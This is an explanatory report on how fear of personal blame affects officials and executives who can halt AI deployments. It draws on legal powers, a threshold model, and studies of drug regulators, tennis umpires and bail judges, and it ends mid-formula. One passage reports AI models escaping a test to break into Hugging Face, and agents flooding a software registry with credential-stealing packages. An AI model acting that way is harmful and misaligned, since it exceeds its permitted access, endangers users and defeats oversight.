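# How fear of personal blame affects people who can halt risky AI deployments

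## Who can halt an AI deployment, and what they can be blamed for

Once a company releases an AI system, it generally stays in use until the company or a government stops it. Only a few people, called overseers in this report, have formal power to stop, delay or withdraw an AI system. A halt is a decision to do any of these things, temporarily or permanently. Overseers include chief executives, company directors, some cabinet secretaries, members of the European Commission and the heads of vehicle agencies. They decide on incomplete evidence, and the people watching can punish them. Scholars of drug regulation and public administration have argued for decades about how the prospect of punishment affects people's judgement.

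An overseer can make two kinds of mistake. A false halt stops something that would have done no serious harm. A missed halt lets something go ahead that then does serious harm.

A false halt is usually more visible than a missed one, and easier to trace to the overseer. Suppose an official orders a popular coding assistant offline because testers have found a way round its safeguards. By evening every customer knows the tool is gone, and news reports name the official. Even if the official was right, nobody can show those customers the harm that the halt prevented. A missed halt makes no news on the day. The harm may come months later, to people who never used the system, after a developer, a business customer, a criminal and several agencies have all played some part. The overseer's part is an omission, and there may be no record of it. But if the harm is large and quick, and the overseer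 had received a written warning, the blame can be far worse than for a false halt.

Personal blame is blame aimed at a named individual, through the press, politics, the law, an employer or online abuse. Blame aimed at an institution falls on the organization, for example as a fine paid from a company's accounts, whereas a dismissal or a threatening phone call falls on one person. Who gets named depends a good deal on the default, which is whatever happens if the overseer does nothing. The person who signs the release is named when a system needs approval to reach the market, and the person who signs the halt is named when a system stays on the market until someone stops it.

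Some further terms come up throughout the research on blame:

- The halt threshold is the probability of serious harm above which an overseer stops a deployment. Someone who acts at 5% has a lower threshold than someone who waits for 50%, and fear of blame matters if it moves that number.
- Blame avoidance is choosing, delaying or passing on a decision in order to escape blame, as when an official sends a hard case to a committee so that no single person decides it.
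- A defensive decision is narrower: picking an option that one thinks second best for the organisation because it protects oneself.
- Under process accountability, superiors or courts judge how someone made a decision. Under outcome accountability they judge how it turned out.

Much of the literature calls the two mistakes "Type I" and "Type II" errors, which is confusing because the labels depend on the starting assumption. Statisticians call wrongly rejecting that assumption a Type I error and wrongly keeping it a Type II error. A false halt is therefore Type I if the product is assumed to be safe, but Type II if it is assumed to be unproven, as drug regulators assume. Writers on regulation use both conventions, sometimes without saying which.

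### The powers in force in December 2026

| Overseer | What they may order | Default | Name on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Delay, restriction or withdrawal of any company product | Off before launch, on afterwards | Yes |
| Board or its safety committee | The same, by vote | Off before launch, on afterwards | A handful of publicly known directors |
| US Commerce Secretary | A licence requirement for exports, including access by foreign nationals | On until ordered, then off until licensed | Yes, if the Secretary signs |
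| US Defense Secretary | Removal of a supplier from the department's systems | On until excluded | Yes |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | On until stopped | The Commission as a body; one commissioner signs |
| US vehicle safety agency (NHTSA) | Recall and repair of defective vehicles | On until stopped | Seldom |
| California's vehicle department (DMV) | Refusal, suspension or revocation of a driverless permit | Off until permitted, then on until suspended | The department |

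A chief executive has the widest power of these people. No statute sets a threshold for withdrawing one's own product, and a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), however, nobody can recall the copies. Someone has to approve a release, but after launch the product stays on sale unless someone acts to withdraw it.

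Boards can overrule or replace a chief executive, but they rarely deal with individual products. OpenAI's board is formally an exception. In September 2024 the company said that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Below board level, safety staff can mostly only advise. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Staff in such a group can object, but they aren't overseers in the sense above.

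Delaware law governs OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, and Delaware judges seldom second-guess an informed decision that directors took in good faith. A director who votes for an expensive halt therefore has little to fear from a lawsuit. Directors who ignore danger are easier to sue. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after a fatal listeria outbreak, because the complaint alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Personal liability, though limited, therefore pushes directors towards halting. Investors push the other way, and there are now more of them. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Anthropic had listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

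The United States has restricted an AI deployment using a law that Congress did not write for that purpose. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department may require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national inside the country. Officials can impose this requirement on a single company by letter. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) called the June 2026 letter to Anthropic the first direct use of export controls on AI model weights. The letter covered only foreign nationals, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, but Anthropic switched off two models for every customer to comply. The Act also exempts such decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so the official who signs one answers mainly to politicians.

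In that case, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter himself. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, he had been out of favour with colleagues, and the letter put him back in a central role. An official who puts their name to a halt can earn credit as well as blame, at least from the people they work for. Axios also described Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the contact for the complaint about Anthropic's safety, although he does not directly oversee AI testing, so someone can influence a halt without being responsible for it.

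The formal American default is still "on until stopped". President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for assessing advanced models, and Mills reported that it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finalised the framework in August but had not published it. Yet Axios judged that Lutnick's controls had "effectively" created a licensing regime. That seems right as a description of incentives, because a company that has seen a competitor receive a letter imposing such controls has good reason to ask permission first, even though the order does not require it.

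The White House has since added a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, with Vice President Vance and Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its agreement with the leading developers includes a 31 December deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that board reviews would follow in January. The agreement is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so it cannot by itself give an auditor legal power to stop anything. An auditor's report could still leave a chief executive more exposed to blame, because a written warning makes a failure to halt much easier to trace.

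The Defense Department has the more limited power to drop a supplier. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* page. The dispute was about what the government could do with the models, so it reveals little about how officials weigh dangerous deployments, but it does show that a cabinet secretary may use a halt power openly and personally.

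Article 93 of the EU's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the kind that underlies chatbots, restrict, withdraw or recall it. Under Article 101, a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office does the work. Providers don't need approval before release, so a model stays available until someone stops it. Commissioners adopt formal decisions as a body and one of them signs, so the official who built the case is less exposed to personal blame than an American cabinet secretary.

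The Commission can't halt a deployment over an incident it never hears about, and it can truthfully say afterwards that it didn't know. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident fits other kinds of AI system better and may leave out many cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI told the AI Office that its models had escaped a test and broken into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But it did not report an incident from two months earlier, in which its agents flooded a public software registry with packages, some of them built to steal users' credentials.

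Vehicle regulation uses both defaults, allowing some deployments until a regulator objects and blocking others until one approves. American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, so a car with automated driving software can go on sale without federal approval. NHTSA, the national vehicle safety agency, can later find a defect and order a recall. In practice, manufacturers announce nearly all recalls themselves, often under pressure from the agency's investigators, and the public sees the company's name. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, by contrast, requires a company to get a permit before running driverless cars on public roads, and it can suspend the permit if it judges the cars unsafe. Under Europe's type-approval system, a national authority must approve a vehicle model before sale.

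### State disclosure laws and the federal bills

The best-known American AI safety laws give people very little new power to halt a deployment. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Senator Scott Wiener's 2025 *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* described SB 53 the same way. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Neither law requires officials to approve a model before release. But SB 53 requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a company whose framework promises not to release a model above some level of risk can be penalized for releasing one.

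Even the incident reporting that SB 53 requires has gaps. Three of its four categories of reportable incident apply only once physical harm has occurred, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and the state's emergency office cannot demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. In November 2026, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom proposed giving California authority to issue emergency shutdown orders. Hashim and colleagues reported that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to start working on the recommendations with the legislature in January.

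Proposals in Congress to let the federal government block AI models have advanced quickly, though none is law. A House bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems that it deems capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). The three most developed proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would give the power to the Commerce Department instead. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three as of 4 December. Under all of them, a new regulator would evaluate advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones.

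Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would keep the default that an AI model can run until someone stops it. The bill's July version has the most detail about how a halt would work. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines that as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and lapse after 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

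Those expiry dates affect the Secretary's exposure to blame, because the model would go back into use if the Secretary did nothing. To keep it off, the Secretary would have to sign again every three months, and Congress would receive a copy each time. Another clause encourages halting, because licensed outside verifiers who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could not easily claim ignorance later. Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards, and note that, unlike the July text, it would not override stronger state laws.

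Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would reverse the default by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. An official would then be on record for permitting a release instead of banning one. The SAFE AI Act draft, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would station government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use, and would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures, including the testing that would supply the evidence for such orders, would not start for 18 months.

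## Predicting which mistake an overseer will avoid

Fear of blame can push an overseer toward halting a deployment or toward letting it proceed, because the default determines which mistake the overseer is blamed for. Predicting how a particular overseer will lean requires knowing how much each mistake would harm that person. The illustrative model below was made for this report and uses invented numbers. It is useful mainly for showing which quantities matter and how much.

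### The halt threshold when blame counts

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a probability p that a system is dangerous, meaning that it will do serious harm if it runs. The decision then depends on these quantities:

- H is the harm if a dangerous system runs.
- B is the benefit that the public loses through a false halt.
- b_M is the personal cost to the overseer of blame for a missed halt.
- b_F is the personal cost to the overseer of blame for a false halt.
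- s is the chance that people recognise a justified halt as justified. If they don't, they blame the overseer just as they would for a false one.

Every quantity except p and s is in the same units, so the overseer gives ten units of blame the same weight as ten units of harm to the public.

If the overseer lets the system run, nothing bad happens unless it is dangerous, so the expected cost is p × (H + b_M). If the overseer halts a harmless system, the public loses B and the overseer pays b_F. If the halted system was dangerous, the public loses nothing, but there is still a chance of 1 − s that nobody realises this, and then the overseer pays b_F for having been right. The expected cost of halting is therefore (1 − p) × (B + b_F) + p × (1 − s) × b_F. Halting is the cheaper choice when

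p > (B + b_F) / (H + B + b_M + s·b_F)

and the right-hand side is the halt threshold. Take H = 100 and B = 10, so that a missed halt does ten times as much damage as a false one.

| What the overseer expects | b_F | b_M | s | Halt threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blame either way | 0 | 0 | any | 9% |
| Equal blame for both mistakes | 20 | 20 | 1 | 20% |
| More blame for a false halt | 40 | 20 | 1 | 29% |
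| The same, but people seldom recognise a justified halt | 40 | 20 | 0.1 | 37% |
| Far more blame for a missed halt | 5 | 200 | 1 | 5% |

Running a system with a 20% chance of being dangerous might do the public 20 units of harm on average, while halting it does 8. An overseer with no fear of blame would halt it, but one whose fear has raised the threshold for halting to 29% lets it run. Fear can also cause unnecessary halts. Running a system with a 7% chance of being dangerous does 7 units of harm on average and halting it does 9.3, but an overseer with a threshold of 5% halts it anyway. With these numbers, wrongly letting a system run does more harm each time than wrongly halting one. But if an overseer sees many more systems at 7% than at 20%, the smaller harms from wrongly halting add up.

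Equal blame for missed and false halts more than doubles the threshold. Blame leaves the decision unchanged only when the ratio of blame for the two mistakes roughly matches the ratio of the damage they cause. Here, the threshold returns to 9% only if the overseer expects ten times as much blame for a missed halt as for a false one, or eleven times if nobody ever recognises a justified halt. The common remark that officials "get blamed either way" is therefore not enough to predict whether an overseer will act, because the prediction depends on the ratio of blame.

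The effect of the chance of vindication, s, depends on the penalty for a false halt. When that penalty is high, cutting s from 1 to 0.1 raises the threshold from 29% to 37%. The same cut makes almost no difference in the last row of the table, because an overseer who faces a penalty of only 5 units for halting has little need to be proved right. The threshold can also exceed 100%. With b_F at 140, b_M at 20 and s at 0.1, the overseer would not halt even a system certain to do serious harm.

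b_F can also be negative. An official in Howard Lutnick's position, for example, may expect credit for a halt whether or not it turns out to be right. With b_F at −5, b_M at 20 and s at 0, the threshold drops to about 4%.

The model takes p as given, but people who would suffer for halting may also read the test results more favorably, and an outsider can't easily tell a favorable reading from a high threshold for halting. The model also allows only two choices, while an overseer can nearly always wait, ask for another study or send the file to someone else.

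### The same drug, on and off the market

An experiment in Tetlock and Boettger's *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (1994) bears on all three choices. Subjects judged how acceptable a drug was for the American market. The experimenters looked at how risky the side effects were, how large the benefits were, whether the drug was already on sale, and whether the subjects felt accountable for their judgement.

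Subjects accepted a drug more readily when it carried less risk or promised more benefit, as one would hope. But they tolerated less risk in a drug that was not yet on sale, especially when they expected to have to answer for their decision. A death from a side effect is the same harm in either case, and the formula without its blame terms gives one threshold for both. So the default was affecting how subjects judged the risk.

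The blame terms could explain this. Someone who approves a new drug becomes a cause of any harm from its side effects, and the victims are identifiable people. If the drug was already on sale, its side effects predate that person's involvement. Moving a product from "off" to "on" therefore raises b_M, which pushes the approver towards keeping it off. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) similarly argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the US Food and Drug Administration gives too much weight to errors of commission, partly to avoid blame.

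When an unapproved drug carried moderate or high risk, accountable subjects were especially likely to procrastinate and to pass the decision to somebody else, even though the drug would have saved many more people than it killed. The formula can't account for this. The same subjects worked harder on the problem, thinking in what psychologists call an integratively complex way, weighing considerations against each other and qualifying their conclusions.

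The effect of stalling depends on the default. If a product needs approval, a regulator who asks for one more study keeps it off the market for the time being without anyone signing a refusal. If the product is already on sale, the same request lets sales continue without anyone signing a permission. Either way, the regulator gets the default outcome and takes less blame than if they had openly chosen it. An American official who refers a worrying AI model to a committee today leaves it in use, because the federal default is "on until stopped". Under an approval requirement like the one in the MONITOR Act, the same referral would keep the model off the market.

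The experiment supports one half of that prediction for AI better than the other. Tetlock and Boettger observed the extra stalling with drugs that were not yet on sale, which is good evidence for what an accountable official would do with the power to approve products. The prediction for products already in use rests on their explanation of the stalling. They think that loss aversion (the tendency to feel a loss more than an equal gain) and blame avoidance reinforce each other when a decision would change the status quo at the expense of identifiable people. Switching off a widely used assistant fits that description, since its customers know who they are and what they have lost. But losing a tool is less serious than losing a relative, so the effect may well be weaker.

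The role of loss aversion in this explanation is in dispute. Vieider (2009), in *The effect of accountability on loss aversion*, found that people who expected to have to justify their decisions to someone else became less loss-averse. If that holds generally, accountability doesn't make people stick to the default by increasing their loss aversion, and anticipated blame would have to explain more of the effect by itself. This fits the threshold model better than the original account, because the model contains no loss aversion. But the model needs people to expect the kind of accountability that comes with victims and accusers, and a request to explain one's reasoning may be much milder.

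Philip Tetlock later made a similar point in an interview with Beck (2017), *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, saying that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said accountability helps when people expect to answer to an audience they respect, don't know that audience's views, and are under no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Few AI overseers are in that position, since a chief executive knows what the investors want and a cabinet secretary knows what the president wants. According to Tetlock, people who know their audience's opinion tend to shift towards it, sometimes deliberately and sometimes without noticing. An overseer's b_M and b_F therefore depend heavily on who is watching, and a new president or new set of shareholders can suddenly change them even if the technology stays the same.

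The third condition matters most after a launch. Tetlock told Beck that when people have to answer for something they can't undo, most of their mental effort goes into showing that they were right and their critics wrong. In an AI company, the person who approved a release may later have to decide whether to withdraw it. If the withdrawal turns out to be justified, it also shows that the release was a mistake. Vindication is therefore embarrassing for this overseer, and s does much less good than it would for somebody who had no part in the launch. The person who signed the release will probably have a higher threshold for withdrawing it than a newcomer looking at the same evidence.

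All of this evidence comes from people whose careers did not depend on the answer. Tetlock himself stressed that the laboratory differs from the real world, where officials answer to several audiences at once and are skilled at managing them. He said that too many audiences can cause paralysis, but doubted that this was the main worry about American government in early 2017.

### Tennis officials under public review

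Professional tennis offers better evidence on one point, because the officials are real, their mistakes are public and a machine can check their calls afterwards. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) studied what happened when players gained the right to challenge line calls in 2006. After a challenge, a system of linked cameras called Hawk-Eye reconstructed where the ball had landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm according to its maker. The stadium screen showed the landing spot to the players, the officials and the crowd, and wrong calls were corrected immediately.

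A call of "out" stops play, so it resembles a halt. A mistaken "out" is a false halt, and a mistaken "in" is a missed one. The new system exposed both, but a mistaken "out" was harder to put right. If the replay shows that a ball called in was out, that normally decides the point. If it shows that a ball called out was in, the rally has already stopped and can't be resumed, so the chair umpire has to decide whether the call hindered play, and either award the point or have it played again. Players can dispute that ruling too. In the model's terms, review raised b_M and, because of this second dispute, probably raised b_F by more.

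Most studies of review cover only the decisions that somebody appealed. Almog and colleagues instead reconstructed the officials' original calls by combining Hawk-Eye's record of every bounce with the tournaments' records of challenges, and they checked this method against video of 43 matches. At some tournaments the cameras were already running before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could judge calls the same way before and after review began. Their sample has 698 men's singles matches, 109 from before review and 589 from after it.

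After review was introduced, officials became more likely to let play continue. They had wrongly called "in" about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and that rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, adjusted for ball speed, score and match type. For balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. The share of all balls within 20 mm of the line that officials called "in" rose from 42.8% to 49.0%. The change built up over months.

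These officials made fewer false halts and missed more necessary ones, as expected from the model when b_F rises by more than b_M. In tennis the two mistakes matter about equally, so H equals B, and an official who did not fear blame would call a ball out when the chance it was out passed 50%. With H and B both at 10, b_F at 10, b_M at 5 and s at 1, that threshold rises to 57%.

Other explanations are possible, and the researchers could rule out only some of them. A leading official from the period told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. Training stayed the same, and for the first couple of years the tours did not use Hawk-Eye results to grade officials, so a formal penalty probably didn't cause the shift. Television replays had exposed bad calls for some time before 2006, but Hawk-Eye added immediate public reversals that affected the match. Officials may also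 have learned from the replays where balls were landing. People judging fast-moving objects tend to call close balls out too often, and this feedback could have corrected that tendency.

The best evidence that officials were not just learning from their mistakes comes from within matches. After a replay overturned a mistaken "in", officials called fewer of the later close balls in, and after it overturned a mistaken "out", they called more of them in. The reaction to a reversed "out" was stronger, by about 8.9 points for each additional reversal. A reversed "out" also moved later calls 11.5 points further towards "in" than an "out" upheld on challenge did. A reversed "in" moved them 6.7 points further towards "out" than an upheld "in" did, though this estimate is less certain. Learning alone would explain why officials correct themselves after a mistake, but there is no obvious reason it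 would make them correct one kind of mistake more than the other.

Within 100 mm of the line, challenges led to the correction of 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls but only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. An official who only wanted to avoid being caught would therefore have had reason to call more balls out. If officials had started by treating the two errors as equally bad, a public reversal of an "out" call must have felt at least one and a half times as unpleasant as a reversal of an "in" call for them to shift toward calling balls in. That figure is rough arithmetic from the published rates, not a finding of the study, but it suggests that how unpleasant a correction is can influence officials more than how likely it is.

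The main estimates have weaknesses. Tournaments did not adopt review at random, and nearly all the matches without it came earlier than the matches with it. On the strictest statistical test, chance could easily produce the 4.1-point fall (p = 0.26), and the 8.6-point rise narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). The evidence is stronger for the 14.5-point contrast between the two sides of the line (p = 0.034). When Almog and colleagues looked only at events they had observed both with and without review, that contrast shrank to 10.2 points, and the sample was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.15).

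The data also describe whole crews, which limits what they can show about personal blame. A chair umpire can overrule a line judge, and the records don't identify individual officials, so nobody can say whether the people who had been embarrassed were the ones who changed. The shift looked stronger in the early rounds of tournaments than from the quarter-finals on, when organisers tend to assign their better officials. Perhaps review influences skilled people less. The researchers did not formally test the difference between rounds, though, and the higher stakes in later rounds may also have an effect.

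The officials' overall error rate within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Someone who looked only at the number of mistakes could easily miss the shift in the mix of errors and conclude that review had done no harm and perhaps a little good.

Whether the new mix is worse depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Almog and colleagues calculated how much harm review prevents per 100 close calls under different assumptions. If both mistakes are equally bad and corrections do no harm, the officials' reaction makes review more valuable, because they made fewer errors in total. Once a mistaken "in" is more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out", the reaction makes review less valuable. At a ratio of ten to one, used for H and B above, review still prevents a good deal of harm, but about 11% less than a planner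 would predict by assuming that officials' decisions would stay the same.

That ratio is why the tennis result matters for AI, where a missed halt may do far more damage than a false one. If false halts are especially awkward to reverse, for example because the company appeals publicly and then disputes compensation, overseers could make fewer wrong halts and the public could still be worse off. However, the direction of the shift may not be the same for AI, because the personal consequences differ. An overseer who lets a dangerous system run after a written warning may lose a career, while a tennis official who wrongly lets play continue loses very little. Tennis officials also find out within seconds whether they were right. When a crew correctly calls a ball out and the player challenges, the screen shows that the call was correct, so s is close to 1, but someone who halts a dangerous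 AI system usually has no such proof.

### Bail judges and the cover of a recommendation

Advisers can change how much blame an overseer faces without changing the danger, as happens with American bail judges. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home without posting money or must pay for release, which many can't afford. Detaining someone who would have behaved is a false halt, and releasing someone who commits another crime is a missed halt.

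*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) models these judges with a special case of the formula above. Albright assumes that judges care only about damage to their reputation, so H and B drop out. A judge who releases somebody who then offends faces an outcry. A judge who detains somebody does less damage to their own reputation. No one can show whether the detention was necessary, because a person in jail has no chance to offend, so s is effectively 0. If money bail always led to detention, the threshold would be b_F divided by b_M.

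People don't always avoid decisions for which they can't be vindicated. Bail judges can't be vindicated for detaining anyone, yet they detain readily because a mistaken detention has so few consequences for them. Before June 2011, Kentucky judges released only 32% of defendants without a money condition, although the state's risk tool rated 90% of cases as low or moderate risk. Here fear of blame pushed judges towards detention, the equivalent of halting a deployment.

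In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone the tool rated low or moderate risk. The tool, a checklist of mostly criminal-history questions that gave 0 to 24 points, did not change. Even before the law, pretrial officers could read the risk level to judges over the phone. Judges could still depart from the recommendation if they gave a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

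Albright used this to distinguish between two theories. If a recommendation affects judges only through the information in it, judges who already knew the risk level should have carried on as before. If it also makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, they should have released more people. Albright examined about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013, comparing those that now came with a recommendation to high-risk cases, which did not. Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off between moderate and high risk, before and after the law.

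Lenient decisions rose by about 50% among the low- and moderate-risk cases. Part of that rise might have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk level, because the law now required them to consider it. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in roughly 80% of cases and, after adjusting for the rest, put the effect of the recommendation alone at 30–40% for cases near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing misdemeanour charges with no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without any tool.

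Cover fits these results well. A judge whose released defendant commits a crime can now point to the legislature, which lowers b_M in the threshold model. The overseer in the last row of the table has a b_F of 5, a b_M of 200 and a threshold of 5%. If an official recommendation to let the system run removes three-quarters of this overseer's blame for a missed halt, the threshold rises to 9%, the level it would have without any blame. Cover then corrects the distortion caused by blame. For an overseer whose threshold is already 29%, the same recommendation would make matters worse by raising the threshold further.

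Albright did not observe blame directly, though, and says only that the results are consistent with this account. The recommendation came from the state legislature, so some judges may have released more people because they thought the law now expected it, or because the recommendation persuaded them that they had been too harsh, rather than because they feared blame. Judges on a phone call that lasts a few minutes may well have also wanted to avoid the small nuisance of giving a reason, even if it takes two words.

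Elections help separate the effect of blame from that of information, because an approaching vote gives a judge no new information about a defendant. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed, so the extra detentions seem to have added little safety. Albright cites earlier work by the same three economists in which judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. Both results look like a temporary rise in b_M, and the second suggests that an accident with one company's AI system could make overseers stricter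 with other companies' systems for a while.

There is less evidence on what happens when someone ignores advice to stop. Albright offers anecdotes. A Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal after a defendant who had received low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics stressed that the decision had gone against the risk assessment. A school therapist described the same pressure from software that flags pupils as high-risk, asking, "you're just going to let them go?" Advice to stop lowers b_F, because someone else called for the halt, and raises b_M, because the warning is on record. For the overseer with a threshold of 29%, advice that cut b_F from 40 to 10 and doubled b_M from 20 to 40 would lower the threshold to 12.5%.

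One person can therefore hold the formal power to halt a deployment while another influences the threshold for halting it. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended a release, the company's leaders could cite that advice in their defense if the model later did harm. A recommendation against release would make going ahead personally risky for them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would put the Commerce Secretary in the Milwaukee prosecutor's position whenever an outside verifier referred a dangerous model. A Secretary who then did nothing and turned out to be wrong would have no defense. A clean report from the same verifier would protect a Secretary who did nothing from blame, and make it harder for one with private doubts about the model to act on them.

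## Checking the prediction against drug regulators

Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) work under both defaults. The default is "off" when they decide whether to approve a new drug and "on" when they later decide whether it should stay on sale. If the default determines which mistake brings blame, the prediction is that the agency will be too slow both to approve drugs and to withdraw them.

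For drug regulators, refusing or delaying a good drug is a false halt, and approving a dangerous one is a missed halt. Viscusi and Zeckhauser call approving a bad drug a Type II error, while Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), call it Type I.

### Fear of the next thalidomide

In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress gave the FDA the power to keep drugs off the market. It extended that power in 1962 after thalidomide, which European doctors prescribed for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had declined to approve thalidomide for American sale. A former FDA employee retells the story in Asterisk from *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency. A Senate subcommittee whose reform bill had stalled leaked Kelsey's refusal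 to the *Washington Post* in July 1962. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the bill in October.

Few officials get a medal for refusing a drug, as Kelsey did with thalidomide. People could see that she was right because other countries had approved the drug and children there had been born with injuries it caused. In the threshold model, her chance of vindication, s, was close to 1, and her penalty for halting, b_F, became negative. An official who refuses a dangerous drug that no other country sells has no such evidence that the refusal was right.

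In the early 1980s, decades after thalidomide, Viscusi and Zeckhauser taught a course in decision analysis to FDA officials and asked why they didn't want to base decisions on uncertain estimates of risk. Most often, the officials answered that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide, even though their agency had kept thalidomide off the US market. This is a recollection from a classroom, and the officials were explaining a general attitude rather than a particular refusal, but they did describe their fear as one of personal responsibility.

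Writers on the FDA often cite a 1974 complaint by Alexander Schmidt, then its commissioner, that Congress had held many hearings to criticise the approval of drugs and none to investigate a failure to approve one. If he was right, any FDA reviewer could see that wrongly withholding approval was safer for their career than wrongly granting it.

The Senate hearings of August 1974 only partly support the prediction. According to the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974), Senator Edward Kennedy opened by saying that some critics thought the FDA's "go slow policies" denied Americans treatments available abroad, while others thought the agency let unsafe and ineffective drugs through. He then called ten current FDA employees and one former employee, all under subpoena.

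In an oral history that the FDA recorded in 1985, Schmidt said that as the new commissioner he had expected to discuss the approval process but faced accusations from the agency's own staff, which he called an ambush. He investigated the charges personally, and a *Washington Post* cartoonist drew him stamping himself "okay". The health secretary then appointed an outside panel, which by Schmidt's account confirmed his findings. Senior staff had meanwhile spent weeks on the affair instead of reviewing drugs, and Schmidt thought it had also damaged morale and weakened managers' authority. Being cleared did not undo this damage, so the prospect of vindication may reassure an overseer less than the formula implies.

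Schmidt's complaint was out of date within five years. In 1979 a House subcommittee held hearings on the approval process, where the physician William Wardell blamed slow approvals for deaths. In 1980 the GAO, Congress's audit office, sent the same subcommittee a report, *FDA Drug Approval*, whose subtitle described approval as a lengthy process that delayed important new drugs. In April 1997 the FDA told Congress that no part of its work received closer scrutiny than the speed of approvals.

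Under the threshold model, equal criticism from both sides leaves a decision undistorted only if the two mistakes do equal harm, and nobody has established that for drugs. This is a reason to doubt an old FDA saying that Schmidt recalled, that an agency criticised about equally from both sides is probably in the right place.

### Weighing deaths caused against deaths prevented

Viscusi and Zeckhauser put the question into a formula. Suppose a drug raises a patient's chance of survival by i through its benefits and lowers it by r through its side effects. Someone who counts a death caused by the drug as w times as bad as a death that the drug could have prevented will accept it only if

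i > w × r

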